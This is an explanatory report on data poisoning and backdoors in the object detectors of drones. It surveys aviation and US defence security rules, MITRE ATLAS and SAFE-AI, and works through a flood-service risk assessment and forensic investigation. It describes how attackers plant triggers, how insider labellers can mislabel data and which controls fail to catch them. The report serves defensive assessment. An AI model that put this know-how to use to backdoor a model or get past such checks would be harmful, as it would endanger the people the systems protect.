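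Nicolas Papernot, then a research scientist at Google Brain, said at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity* (2019) that machine-learning researchers tend to measure a model's average performance, whereas security may depend more on the worst case. An F1 score of 0.918 describes average performance and may not reveal a backdoor, which is a worst case that somebody has designed.

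Even the usual way of announcing software faults only partly suits AI. Security teams catalogue software vulnerabilities and rate their severity so that users can install patches, but a weakness in AI can be inherent in how a model learns, as Stanford HAI's *How Unique Are the Risks Posed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2021) explains. A catalogue would still be useful for poisoning, because it could list tampered versions of public datasets and every developer who had used one would know to check. But those developers would then have to retrain and retest their models, which is much more work than installing a patch.

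### How aviation checks code and learned behaviour

Aviation regulators have long required evidence beyond good test results. For example, if a drone must return to its pod when its battery falls below 25%, engineers traditionally link that requirement to a part of the design, the code that implements it and the tests that check it. An auditor can follow these links in both directions. A line of code that classified ambulances with orange squares as trucks would stand out because no requirement calls for it.

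"Find at least 90% of ambulances" is a valid requirement for a learned detector, but it can't be traced to particular parameters. The whole model carries it out, using the same parameters as the backdoor. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) notes that learned behaviour may be difficult to describe fully by breaking requirements down into smaller ones. It adds that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it".

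EASA therefore proposes "learning assurance" in its 2024 concept paper. The developer has to show, with adequate confidence, that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model performs well enough on new data. Much of the evidence concerns the data. The developer sets requirements for labelling images accurately, tracing them to their origin, protecting them from corruption and keeping training and test images independent. It also has to consider poisoning as a security threat and verify that its countermeasures work.

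This would catch more than a code review, but some tampering could still get through. A developer using outside data may choose a later stage as the data's "origin", as long as it explains how the data was handled before that. Much of the opportunity to tamper with the Ukrainian drone footage comes before it reaches the company that trains a model. EASA also suggests checking for poisoning before a model enters service with a technique called STRIP, which blends a picture with other pictures and checks whether the model's answer stays suspiciously constant. That can expose a picture containing a trigger, but a developer who doesn't know the trigger may have no such picture to test.

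EASA acknowledges that no protective measure has proved effective in all cases, and that an AI system's protection may weaken faster than standard aviation technology's. It therefore wants these systems to fail safely under unforeseen attacks. For now, it would accept the kind of learning that detectors use only in AI components outside the highest levels of safety criticality.

The approach is still guidance, not settled law. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) criticises it for setting high-level objectives with little advice on how to trace assumptions about a system's operation through to the neural network. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. In June 2026, it published a proposed third issue of the concept paper, which extends the guidance to operations with a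 remote human user or none at all (EASA, 2026). A rooftop drone that flies its missions almost unaided comes close to this kind of operation.

### How much of this is new?

Grotto, Falco and Maifeld-Carucci, in *Response to "Request for Information"* (2021), urged NIST not to treat AI risk as a separate category. They recommended a "rebuttable presumption" that AI risks are extensions of familiar digital risks until someone shows otherwise. They wanted organisations to try improving their existing rules first, and to write new ones only if that proved impossible. Grotto had helped develop NIST's cybersecurity framework, so he knew the existing rules well.

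Much about poisoning supports this view. An attacker who buys an expired domain, bribes a labelling contractor or steals an employee's password is using methods older than machine learning. The main defences are also familiar, including access controls, signatures, hashes and supplier checks. Even a backdoored model resembles a well-known kind of insider, who works normally until it is time to do damage. Sheh and colleagues suggest that organisations without AI expertise treat the system as an unknown, untrained person doing the same job, and apply their usual procedures for human risks. For poisoning, they might do better to imagine someone an opponent has recruited.

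Separate treatment can also distract from more urgent work. Sheh and colleagues point out that central IT departments often can't manage the computers on board a drone. A policy that bans unmanaged devices may then lead people to ignore the risks those computers bring. Papernot cited computer scientist Butler Lampson's rule that the risk of a loss is the cost of recovering from it multiplied by its probability. As an invented example, suppose a police service thinks that a break-in through the drone's link to the dispatch system would cost $1 million and has a 2% chance of happening in a year. The expected loss is $20,000. If a backdoor in the detector would cost $5 million but has a 1 in 10,000 chance, the expected loss is $500. Nobody knows the real probability of a backdoor, but no source has publicly confirmed one in a deployed drone's camera system, so most police services should probably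 secure the dispatch link first. Better access controls would also block some poisoning routes.

Ordinary security controls miss some kinds of tampering. Images of a scene staged for the camera pass every file check, and a supplier can sign a model that contains a backdoor and deliver it intact. The drone can then label an ambulance as a truck even though every familiar control worked correctly. Catching these cases requires checks on the images and on the model's behaviour, which ordinary security procedures don't include.

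Grotto and colleagues expected to find substantial gaps of this kind, so the disagreement is smaller than it first appears. NIST took a similar position in its 2023 framework, recommending that organisations draw on existing security guidance but saying that earlier guidance could not fully address several problems, including attacks on machine learning and models trained outside an organisation's security controls. NIST is now revising the framework, according to a notice on the web page for its *Framing Risk* (2023). An organisation could apply both views by adding training data and models to its existing procedures for purchasing, access and changes, and creating new procedures only for whatever those do not cover.

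### A test for an AI-specific risk

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology report classes a weakness as an AI vulnerability if it arises only because of AI, and as a software vulnerability if it comes from the software and would exist without AI. Some weaknesses count as both. This rule is sensible but hard to apply. The report places label tampering and insecure supply chains in both categories, but it classes insider threats as purely AI vulnerabilities, even though dishonest employees can damage any kind of system.

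An organisation can identify AI-specific risks more clearly if it first assumes that its ordinary controls have worked: only authorised people have changed any files, every file has arrived intact, and reviewers have read all the code and corrected its faults. If the harm could no longer happen, the organisation should treat the risk as an ordinary security problem. If it could still happen, the organisation should consider whether the risk would remain if hand-written rules replaced the learned model under the same controls. If it wouldn't, the risk is AI-specific.

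| Scenario | Could it still happen if ordinary controls worked? | Would it still happen with hand-written rules? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A line of code renames long ambulances | No | – | Ordinary |
| An intruder with a stolen password relabels photographs | No | – | Ordinary |
| Someone fakes the drone's GPS signal | Yes | Yes | Not AI-specific |
| An authorised labeller leaves out certain boxes | Yes | No | AI-specific |
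| Someone stages a scene for the camera | Yes | No | AI-specific |
| A supplier delivers a signed model with a backdoor | Yes | No | AI-specific |

In the last case, a dishonest supplier could also hide a harmful rule in hand-written code, but the test assumes that reviewers would find it there. That assumption overstates how reliable code review is, so a borderline result is worth checking again. Ordinary risks also matter, because controls fail in practice.

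Organisations should repeat the test after an incident, because a problem that ordinary security could have prevented may still need an AI-specific repair. Stopping the intruder with the stolen password is a matter of access control. But once the intruder has relabelled the photographs, changing the password will not remove what the detector has learned from them. The company has to find the altered images and replace every model trained on them.

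## Putting the risk into security rules: the US defence department's guide of July 2025

A dishonest labeller can put the same wrong labels into a training set as an intruder with a stolen password, but most security controls are aimed at the intruder. Large organisations use written rules to decide which controls a system needs, so those rules have to cover both threats. One detailed public example is the Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025). The department, which now calls itself the Department of War, issued the first version in July 2024 and the second on July 14, 2025.

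### What the guide covers and how far it binds

The guide applies to any AI system that the department runs, or that a contractor runs for it, so it would cover the detector in an army surveillance drone. It does not apply to systems already in use, but units should draw on it when they update those systems and in their yearly reviews.

Very little of the guide is binding in itself. The department describes it as tailoring guidance and best practices, and leaves each programme to choose suitable security controls. A control is a specific safeguard, such as limiting who can change a file, and those in the guide come from NIST's catalogue. However, a separate, binding instruction on risk management requires officials to assess and authorise every system before it operates. A programme can leave out a control, but it must record the omission in its security plan, where the authorising official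 can see it. If the omission leaves a risk open, the programme must track that risk until somebody resolves it.

The guide leaves standards for a model's performance to other documents. This division could cause organisations to miss poisoning. If a model labels an ambulance "truck", the mistake may be both a performance error and a security incident, but testers could treat it as an ordinary error and never tell the security team.

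### A detector's path through the rules

Suppose an army unit wants to buy the fictional company's detector for its drones. The Department of Defense lists "poisoned datasets used in model development" among the threats in buying AI. It wants cybersecurity staff to help set the requirements from the start, and it wants those requirements in the contract. The AI team, which includes data scientists, data owners and lawyers, should begin a data security plan before the purchase. The supplier has to meet the same security standards as the unit, and documents on the data's origin and reliability should help the unit assess what it is buying. An F1 score of 0.918 would not be enough, and the department also wants tests under realistic, contested conditions because trust in the supply chain deals with most of these threats but not all.

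The guide gives seven groups a role in protecting the data and the model during development. Data scientists acquire and prepare the data, data owners decide who may use it, and privacy officers check that its handling follows the rules on provenance. Cybersecurity teams set up access controls and encryption to protect datasets from unauthorised access, breaches and poisoning. Only their description mentions poisoning, and none of the seven includes checking labels. A security team can find out who opened a file, but it may not be able to spot a wrong label, such as an ambulance marked as a truck in an aerial photograph.

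The computers and software that run the model need an authorisation to operate, but the model does not need its own. The model's team assesses it and adds the evidence to the host system's authorisation file, including where the model came from, how the developer trained it, and the results of scans and tests. An assessor reviews the file, and the authorising official decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The department concedes that there is no "one-size-fits-all answer" to how much evidence is enough. For weapons systems, including autonomous vehicles, the unit must also follow the department's directive on autonomy in weapons.

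Once the drone is in service, system owners and cybersecurity teams share responsibility for its security. Adding a new model to an approved system typically doesn't require a new authorisation, although the cybersecurity team has to check the model first and the authorising official can require one. This makes frequent updates practical, but retraining can also let in poisoned footage. The unit should therefore ask the same questions about the new training data as it asked about the original data.

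AI and cybersecurity staff also monitor the system together, and the cybersecurity team reviews the controls at least once a year. Monitoring is meant to detect "deviations from expected, trained behavior". A backdoor does not fit this description well, because the model behaves as it was trained to, though not as its owner expects.

### The rows on poisoning

Appendix B of the guide has two tables for each stage, one linking threats to general measures and the other listing controls. In the acquisition tables, the threat is a supply chain compromise, which can affect hardware, data, software or the model. The measure is to set standards and find trustworthy suppliers.

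The development table has a row called "model poisoning", which also covers what most researchers call data poisoning. It describes an attacker who gains access to the training environment and then does one of three things:

- adds new data without altering the original, as Chen and colleagues did with their pictures of people in sunglasses
- changes existing images or labels
- alters the training process or the model, as in BadDet+

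According to the row, the resulting weakness may be hard to detect, a trigger can activate it later, and the altered data may arrive through the supply chain. This accurately summarises the experiments. The recommended measures are configuration control, user identification, encryption, and monitoring to ensure that the model trains on "the correct data".

Those measures are suited to stopping an attacker who has to break in. A labeller already has access and, until somebody checks, decides what counts as correct data. The acquisition table covers labellers who work for an outside firm, but only by advising the department to choose a trustworthy firm.

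The guide is also inconsistent about poisoning after deployment. Its text names data poisoning as a threat to models in use, but none of the 23 rows in the table for that stage mentions it. The closest are "Continue Training After Deployment" and "Erode Model Integrity". A programme team working only from the tables could consider poisoning before the first flight but overlook it when retraining the model on the drone's own footage.

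### Testing the controls on two attackers

The guide's main text names five controls for model development, with their NIST catalogue codes. Integrity checks (SI-7) look for unauthorised changes to files, for example by comparing hashes. Code review here means static code analysis (SA-11(1)), in which a program searches source code for faults without running it. Audit (AU-6) means examining records of who did what on the system. Monitoring (SI-4) means watching for attacks and unusual activity on the system as they happen.

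The fifth, SR-8, stands for supply-chain risk management in general, but the control itself is only an agreement that suppliers will notify the customer about problems such as a compromise. It does not involve inspecting what they deliver. The guide also lists testing and analysis of suppliers' products, but marks it only for the infrastructure, not for models. For a model, the nearest equivalent is a control for validating that a component is genuine and unaltered. If the supplier had trained the detector on poisoned images, it could pass that check with a backdoor in it.

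Suppose that the fictional company hashes its 10,000 photographs on Monday. On Tuesday, an outsider uses an employee's stolen password to add orange squares to 100 stored photographs of ambulances and change their labels to "truck". The second attacker is one of the company's 20 labellers, whose batch of 500 photographs includes 25 of the old long-bodied ambulance. The labeller marks all 25 as trucks. The table includes four further controls from the appendix that might help against the labeller.

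| Control | Would it expose or stop the outsider? | Would it expose or stop the labeller? |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity check (SI-7) | Yes, unless the outsider can also replace Monday's hashes | No, the wrong label is the original version |
| Static code analysis (SA-11(1)) | No | No |
| Notification agreement (SR-8) | Only if the intrusion is at a supplier that discovers it | Only if an outside labelling firm finds out |
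| Audit review (AU-6) | Probably, from an odd login or 100 overwritten files | No, the records show normal work |
| System monitoring (SI-4) | Possibly, while it is happening | No |
| Separation of duties (AC-5) | It limits what one stolen account can do | Yes, if another person checks the labels |
| Approval by two people (CM-5(4)) | Yes, one stolen account is not enough | Only if the second person looks at the photographs |
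| Personnel screening (PS-3) | No | It might keep the labeller from being hired |
| Procedures for insider incidents (IR-4(6)) | No | Only once somebody is suspicious |

Three of the five controls in the main text have a fair chance of exposing the outsider, but none of the five would expose the labeller on its own. Separation of duties and approval by two people could expose the labeller, but they are two of about 200 entries in the list for the development stage, and no entry mentions labels. Two people could also approve a batch without opening any of the photographs. The company would have to add its own rule that the second person must relabel some of the photographs without seeing the first person's answers.

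Even that check needs some interpretation. Suppose honest labellers get 2% of photographs wrong, and a reliable reviewer relabels 50 random photographs from each batch of 500. The reviewer will find one error on average in an honest batch and between three and four in the dishonest one. But the chance of finding three or more errors in an honest batch is

$$1 - \sum_{k=0}^{2}\binom{50}{k}(0.02)^k(0.98)^{50-k} \approx 0.08$$

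One or two of the 19 honest labellers would probably have an error rate about as high as the dishonest labeller's. The number of errors therefore wouldn't identify the dishonest labeller, but the content of the errors might, because most of that person's errors would involve the same vehicle. An ordinary quality report that gives only each person's error rate wouldn't show this pattern.

Audit records become more useful at that point because they can show which other photographs the labeller handled. Under another control in the appendix, CM-2(3), an organisation keeps earlier configurations, which could include the detector from before the tampering.

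### ATLAS: a catalogue of attacks

The threats in Appendix B come largely from ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. ATLAS groups attacks by what the attacker is trying to achieve at each step. According to *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), it had 14 of these aims, called tactics, in April 2025. They range from reconnaissance to the final impact, and each has one or more techniques for achieving it.

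A poisoning attack can use several of these techniques in sequence. For example, an attacker might buy an expired web domain ("Acquire Infrastructure") and replace the pictures there ("Poison Training Data"). A company then downloads them ("ML Supply Chain Compromise: Data") and trains a detector that contains a backdoor ("Backdoor ML Model"). Finally, the attacker puts an orange square on an ambulance ("Physical Environment Access"), and the drone labels it as a truck ("Evade ML Model"). Listing the steps is useful because the company only has to block one of them. For instance, it could check the pictures' hashes, even if it had no way of finding the backdoor later.

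ATLAS includes techniques that attackers have used in the real world and techniques that researchers and red teams have demonstrated. A technique's presence in the catalogue therefore does not mean that anyone has used it against a drone. The guide's tables can become outdated because MITRE keeps updating ATLAS, so the department directs readers to the ATLAS website for details.

### SAFE-AI: from threats to controls

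SAFE-AI is a MITRE method for choosing controls, intended for people who assess the security of AI systems. It divides a system into four parts: the environment it runs in, the software platform, the model and the data. For each threat, Kressel and colleagues explain the concern, list relevant controls for each part and describe the risk that remains. They identify 100 controls from NIST's catalogue that AI may affect. They also supply interview questions for assessors to ask a system's owners, along with expected answers.

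The table gives their entries for the threats closest to the two attackers, with the controls in plain words.

| Threat | Controls listed for the data | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Restrict actions without a login, remove unneeded functions, protect data in transit, monitor the system, validate inputs | The trusted data used for comparison may be incomplete or unrepresentative |
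| Unchecked changes to data from suppliers | Staff training, supply-chain policy, provenance, careful purchasing | A trusted source may itself be compromised without knowing it |
| Insiders | An insider-threat programme, protection of stored data, monitoring, hidden markers that reveal theft | The controls make abuse harder and easier to identify, but can't eliminate it |

The last column is the method's main advantage over the defence department's tables, which do not list the risks that remain after each measure. Kressel and colleagues warn several times that access controls do not address insiders, and refer assessors to the separate entry for insiders.

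That entry lists separation of duties for the environment and the platform, but not for the data, where a dishonest labeller does the damage. An assessor who followed the table closely might check whether anyone can approve a program they wrote, but overlook labellers who can approve their own labels.

Whether input validation helps against poisoned data depends on how an organisation interprets it. SAFE-AI recommends it for this purpose, while the guide lists it only for systems already in use. Input validation usually means rejecting data in the wrong format, such as a bounding box that lies outside the picture. The false label "truck" is in the right format, so it would pass. The control would help only if the company extended it to check whether the label matches the photograph.

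Kressel and colleagues also recognise that an attacker could physically interfere where data is collected, which would include staging a scene for a camera. They list tamper detection as the control and consider the remaining risk the same as for systems without AI. This seems right for an attacker who damages a sensor. It is less convincing for one who leaves orange squares on the roofs of parked trucks, because no device has been tampered with, and a camera without a learning system behind it would only record the squares.

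### NIST's control overlays and the EU's Article 15

Kressel and colleagues wrote their method partly because NIST had not yet adapted its catalogue to AI. NIST has since started to do so with a series of overlays, which are ready-made selections of controls adjusted for a particular kind of system. In January 2026, it published an outline for predictive AI, the category that best fits an object detector. NIST (2026) assumes that an organisation already has a standard set of controls for systems of moderate importance, and adds what AI requires. For instance, the record of approved configurations should also cover data pipelines and model settings. Developers should define acceptable levels of trust in the training data, and organisations should not deploy a model that does not meet its targets.

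The experiments do not fully support the outline's expectation that automated monitoring tools will identify poisoning attempts. Most of the filters compared in *RPP* missed the large majority of the Narcissus images. Neither of the outline's two worked cases, predicting equipment failure and screening job applicants, involves cameras. NIST asked reviewers whether AI needs controls that the catalogue lacks, and an independent check of labels would be a good candidate.

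NIST planned a full draft for the spring of 2026 and final versions in 2027, but on October 20, 2026, the January outline was still the newest document listed on the project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. The new name follows an executive order of September 29 that replaces the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). NIST renamed the project but left its earlier documents unchanged.

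Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to include, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and the poisoning of pretrained components, but it does not prescribe particular controls. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not cover an army's targeting drone. A fire service's search drone would not be excluded, but Article 15 would apply to it only if its AI counted as high-risk. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

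### What has changed in US defence law

The US Congress has been moving from guidance towards binding duties for the military. Section 1512 of the defence authorisation act for the 2026 fiscal year, which became law on December 18, 2025, requires the department to adopt a security policy for all the AI it uses, extending its existing rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* lists data poisoning among the risks that the policy must address. According to GovWin's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?*, the department had 180 days to adopt the policy, with a deadline in mid-June 2026. Anyone who uses the guide should therefore check whether a newer policy overrides it.

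Section 1513 concerns the AI that the department buys. It calls for a security framework that covers data poisoning, adversarial tampering and insider threats, as Apollo Research's *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025) explains. Naming insiders separately improves on the guide's row about poisoning, though the effect will depend on the controls the department chooses. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) notes that the department must weigh the costs of security requirements against their benefits.

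Unlike the guide, the framework could bind suppliers. Once it exists, the department has to write it into its purchasing regulations and into CMMC, its programme for certifying contractors' cybersecurity, according to Mondaq's *CMMC for AI*. A company that sold the army a detector would then have to comply as a condition of its contract. Adding the framework to CMMC may take longer than Congress expected, because the department's online library now includes a memo on suspending the programme's second phase.

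In September 2025, two months after the guide, the department also announced a new system for managing cybersecurity risk, built around automation and continuous monitoring. The guide follows the older framework, but in July 2026 the department's CIO still listed both the guide and that framework's main instruction. More automation should help against the outsider, whose intrusion leaves traces in a computer system. It will do little about the labeller unless somebody also automates checking labels against photographs.

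Further duties may follow. On December 8, 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill for the 2027 fiscal year, which had not yet become law. An earlier House draft, the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA CITI PRINT FINAL*, included a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities in the department, though negotiators do not always keep provisions from early drafts. Such a programme could start to show how often poisoning happens in military systems, which nobody outside them can now estimate. But it would miss cases that nobody had recognised as poisoning, and a crew whose drone mistakes one ambulance for a truck has little reason to report an attack.

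## A worked risk assessment for one drone programme

Suppose a county flood service wants to buy two drones that search flooded streets for vehicles. The drones mark each vehicle on a map, and boat crews then check whether anyone is inside. The supplier trained the drones' object detector on 100,000 aerial photographs. The service has no data scientists, and its head of flight operations has two weeks to assess the risk.

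### What the drone has learned, and from whom

The head of flight operations first asks the supplier which parts of the drone learned from data.

| Component | Learned? | Where its data came from | Who could have altered the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle detector | Yes | A public pretrained model, 96,000 purchased photographs, and 4,000 photographs of the county's last flood | The model's publisher, the photo sellers, a labelling firm, the supplier's staff |
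| Thermal person finder | Yes | The supplier doesn't know | Unknown |
| Obstacle avoidance | Yes | The drone maker's test flights | The maker's staff |
| Route planner | No, engineers wrote its rules | – | – |

The supplier's "don't know" belongs in the assessment. Sheh and colleagues call it an open question whether an organisation that lacks the resources to manage opaque AI, or whose suppliers won't cooperate, should use it at all.

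The 4,000 flood photographs deserve the most attention. The supplier used them last, to adapt the detector to muddy water and half-submerged cars, so they probably have a disproportionate effect on its behaviour in a flood. A firm with six labellers drew the bounding boxes, which nobody checked.

The motive for tampering with the training data is harder to identify. A thief who wanted to hide a van in an evacuated street could cover it with a tarpaulin instead. A labeller might hold a grudge, and a hostile state might want rescues to fail, though one county would be an odd target. The supplier is a more attractive target if it sells the same detector to 40 other services. This is not enough to estimate a probability, but it is a reason to ask the supplier who else uses the model.

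The next step is to decide which error would do the most harm. If the detector reports a car that isn't there, a boat crew wastes a trip. If it calls a car a van, almost nothing changes, because crews check both. If it misses a car with people inside, they may die. The assessment should therefore concentrate on missed vehicles. An authorised labeller could cause them by leaving out boxes, without breaking any ordinary security control, so the risk is AI-specific by the test given earlier.

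### A risk entry that somebody can check

Many organisations would reduce all this to "the AI may be hacked". The table compares an entry like that with one the service could use.

| | Weak entry | Usable entry |
|---|---|---|
| What could happen | The AI may be hacked | A labeller leaves out the boxes around cars with a certain roof marking, and the detector then misses such cars |
| Harm | High | No boat goes to an occupied car |
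| Likelihood | Medium | Unknown: no confirmed case in a deployed drone, but six labellers had the opportunity |
| Present controls | Firewall, passwords | The supplier hashes its files, but nobody has checked the boxes |
| Evidence to collect | – | A second person labels the 4,000 flood photographs without seeing the first labels; a test flight over cars with common roof markings |
| Owner | IT department | The head of flight operations, by name |
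| Decision | Monitor | Fly only under the written limits; reassess after every model update |

Nobody could show that the weak entry is wrong or say when the work on it is finished. Each line of the usable entry gives somebody something to do or dispute. The supplier might reply, for instance, that it did check the boxes, and the service could then ask for the results.

The owner should be someone who can ground the drones. Sheh and colleagues suggest assigning each security control to a responsible individual, and the same approach works here. The IT department could own the file hashes, but it has no authority over flights and probably wouldn't hear about a missed car.

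### How many photographs to check

The supplier offers to let the service look at a random sample of the training photographs. If somebody has altered a share $r$ of them, the chance that a random photograph is untouched is $1-r$, and the chance that $n$ of them are all untouched is $(1-r)^n$. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one altered photograph, this has to fall to 0.05, which gives

$$n = \frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(1-r)}$$

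| Poisoning rate | Photographs to check | Time at 30 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 7 minutes |
| 3% | 99 | 50 minutes |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 25 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 250 hours |

(The formula assumes a very large collection. With exactly 10 altered photographs among 100,000, about 25,900 would be enough.)

Most known attacks on detectors that change only the data fall in the upper half of this table. Ma and colleagues altered about 3% of the images to hide people wearing a T-shirt, and BadDet altered far more. Spending an hour checking a random sample is therefore well worth it, even though it can't rule out an attack that needs fewer images.

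These numbers all assume that the reviewer recognises every altered photograph she sees. If she notices only half of them, the effective poisoning rate halves and the required sample doubles from 2,995 photographs to 5,990. With clean-label poisoning, she may notice almost none, in which case no sample would be large enough.

Honest mistakes also make tampering harder to spot. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, a sample of 2,995 photographs contains three altered ones on average, along with about 60 ordinary errors if honest labellers get 2% of photographs wrong. The reviewer should therefore sort the errors by vehicle, marking and labeller.

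The risk entry greatly reduces this work. If all 100 altered photographs are among the 4,000 from the flood, the poisoning rate in that batch is 2.5%, and a sample of 119 is enough. One person could check all 4,000 in about 33 hours, which fits into the two weeks, whereas checking all 100,000 would take 833 hours.

### What a scanner adds

The supplier also has a scanner that looks for altered photographs. Suppose it catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. If 100 of 100,000 photographs are altered, it finds 80 and misses 20. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 clean ones, so only about one in 63 flagged photographs is altered.

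A vendor's demonstration could look far better if many of its images were altered. Suppose half were, as in the collections Liezenga and colleagues used. If the scanner still caught 80% of altered images and wrongly flagged 5% of clean ones, about 94% of the images it flagged would be altered.

The scan is still useful despite the poor ratio, because it raises the share of altered photographs from 0.1% in the whole collection to 1.6% among those flagged. A reviewer who samples the flagged photographs needs to look at 189 for a 95% chance of seeing an altered one, compared with 2,995 without the scan, though she still has to be able to recognise it as altered.

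An organisation can learn very little from the number of flags alone, because the same scanner would flag 5,000 photographs in a clean collection and 5,075 in this one. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) gives a real example from a tool that examines how a trained classifier represents its training pictures. On a clean collection similar to CIFAR-10, the tool could flag about 3% of the pictures, depending only on the random starting point of training. Yet when altered pictures made up half of one class, its clustering step flagged nothing in five runs, because it looks for a suspicious minority within each class and that class had none.

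### Limiting the harm if the checks fail

The service should also plan for a backdoor that gets past every check. The cheapest precaution is to let the drone add places to the search list but never remove any. Crews will then still visit a car the drone misses, although they may arrive late because they go to the marked cars first. To limit the delay, the service could set a deadline for a boat to reach every street, whatever the map shows.

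Human confirmation of each box the detector draws won't catch a car it missed, so somebody has to check the places where the drone found nothing. If the drone surveys 1,000 map squares and reports 900 empty, one person spending ten seconds on each picture can check all 900 in two and a half hours, and five people can do it in half an hour. They should see the pictures without the detector's boxes, or they will tend to look where the boxes are.

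A second sensor helps only if it can detect what the first one missed, so the service has to test it in flood conditions. Paint on a roof may not affect a thermal camera, but a car that has stood in cold water for hours may not show up on one either. A laser scanner, which measures height, would be better at finding a car-shaped bump above the water. If the second sensor's software learned from the same wrong labels, much of the benefit would be lost.

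*A separately trained model.* Suppose a marking makes the main detector miss 92% of the cars that carry it, and a second detector misses 10% of all cars, marked or not. If their errors are independent, both detectors miss only 9.2% of marked cars. For the errors to be independent, the second detector needs different photographs, different labellers and a different pretrained model. It also produces its own false alarms, which send boats to more empty places.

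*A trusted earlier version.* The supplier still has the detector from before it added the flood photographs. Running both versions on the same footage would reveal cars that the old one marks and the new one misses. This can help detect tampering in the 4,000 photographs but not in the pretrained model, which both versions share. Sheh and colleagues report a workshop question about whether the same attack could also damage the systems needed for recovery. The service should therefore keep its copy of the old version offline.

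### Whether to fly

The service has to compare the drones with its current practice of sending boats from street to street. Sheh and colleagues say it may be appropriate to accept a less well-understood risk for a time if the new technology greatly reduces risks elsewhere. A drone that finds most stranded cars within an hour would meet that condition, provided boats still visit the other streets.

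The head of flight operations therefore approves the detector under the written limits. Crews may use the thermal finder to locate people but never to rule that a car is empty, since nobody knows what data it was trained on. She will ground the drones if the supplier changes the model without notice, or if the test flight shows that a roof marking makes the detector miss cars it otherwise finds. If the service had too few boats to visit the unmarked streets, she should refuse approval, because an unnoticed backdoor could then determine who gets help.

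### Investigating a missed car

Suppose the drones pass the test flight, which covers roof racks, fleet numbers and tarpaulins. In the next flood, a boat crew finds a family in a silver car with an orange cross on its roof. A drone had passed over the car twice without marking it.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, advise investigators to collect whatever will disappear first. For the flood service, this means the original video frames and the detector's output, including boxes with too little confidence to appear on the map. A confidence just below the threshold would suggest a difficult image, while one close to zero would be harder to explain. Investigators would then collect the flight logs, the camera settings and the exact model file. The supplier may update the model within days, and investigators could then test a different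 detector from the one that missed the car. The service can guard against this by recording the model file's hash on every flight, so that investigators can check they have the right version.

The training photographs are the most durable evidence and often the most revealing, but the supplier has them, so the service should have secured access in its contract. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a general problem in which the people who notice the harm can seldom reach the evidence that would best explain it. They call their method a first scaffold, which nobody has yet tested on a body of real investigations, and their main example is a financial chatbot. But their list of causes includes the possibility that nobody attacked the system, which investigators of a suspicious failure can easily forget.

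| Possible cause | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Coding fault | The model finds the car when someone runs the saved frame through it outside the drone's software | The model misses the car there too |
| Sensor fault | Only one drone has the problem, or its errors fall in one part of the picture | The other drone's camera gives the same result |
| Unfamiliar conditions | The detector also misses plain cars in the same water and light | It finds the plain cars next to this one |
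| Honest labelling errors | Similar training photographs have missing boxes, spread across labellers or explained by their instructions | Similar photographs have correct boxes |
| Evasion | Covering the marking restores the box, and the training photographs contain nothing like it | Covering the marking changes nothing |
| Poisoning | The miss occurs only in detectors trained with certain photographs, and the labels or images in them show signs of deliberate alteration | Detectors trained without those photographs miss the car as well |

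The investigators should start with the quick tests. Replaying the frame takes minutes and could save weeks of searching through photographs. They can then park the silver car beside a plain one, film both, cover the cross and film them again. If the cross is responsible, a coding or sensor fault becomes unlikely, but either poisoning or evasion could still be the cause.

The investigators need the training data to tell these two apart. If some of the photographs contain orange crosses, the supplier can retrain the detector with and without those photographs, as in the earlier test of a suspect batch. An evasion pattern wouldn't depend on them, though it might work less well on every retrained detector if somebody had designed it for the original. Finding no crosses would suggest evasion or unfamiliarity, but it wouldn't quite rule out poisoning, because attacks such as FLIP leave the trigger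 out of the training images.

### Tracing an error back to the training data

Often nobody knows which photographs to suspect. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that traces a misclassified input back to the poisoned training data. It divides the training data into groups by their effect on the model's parameters, then makes the model "unlearn" one group and checks whether the error remains. If it does, that group was not needed for the error, so the tool rules it out and divides the rest again. The samples that remain should be the poisoned ones. In tests on image and malware classifiers, more than 98% of the samples the tool identified were poisoned, and it found about 97% or more of all the poisoned samples.

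The same procedure can separate poisoning from evasion. An evasion attack relies on fine details of the finished model, and unlearning any large part of the data disturbs those details. The error then changes no matter which group the model unlearns, and the tool reports that poisoning was not the cause. Shan and colleagues tested this on four evasion methods and on ordinary mistakes, with 100 cases of each on each of five datasets. The tool classified none of these 2,500 cases as poisoning.

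This is strong evidence for classifiers, but the flood service uses a detector. The supplier would also have to run the tool, because it requires the model and all the training data. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) found that the method works less well on unbalanced data, and drone collections are often unbalanced, with many cars and few ambulances. Shan and colleagues warn that an attacker might stage an error to incriminate an innocent data provider, and they want a person to confirm the result before anyone acts on it.

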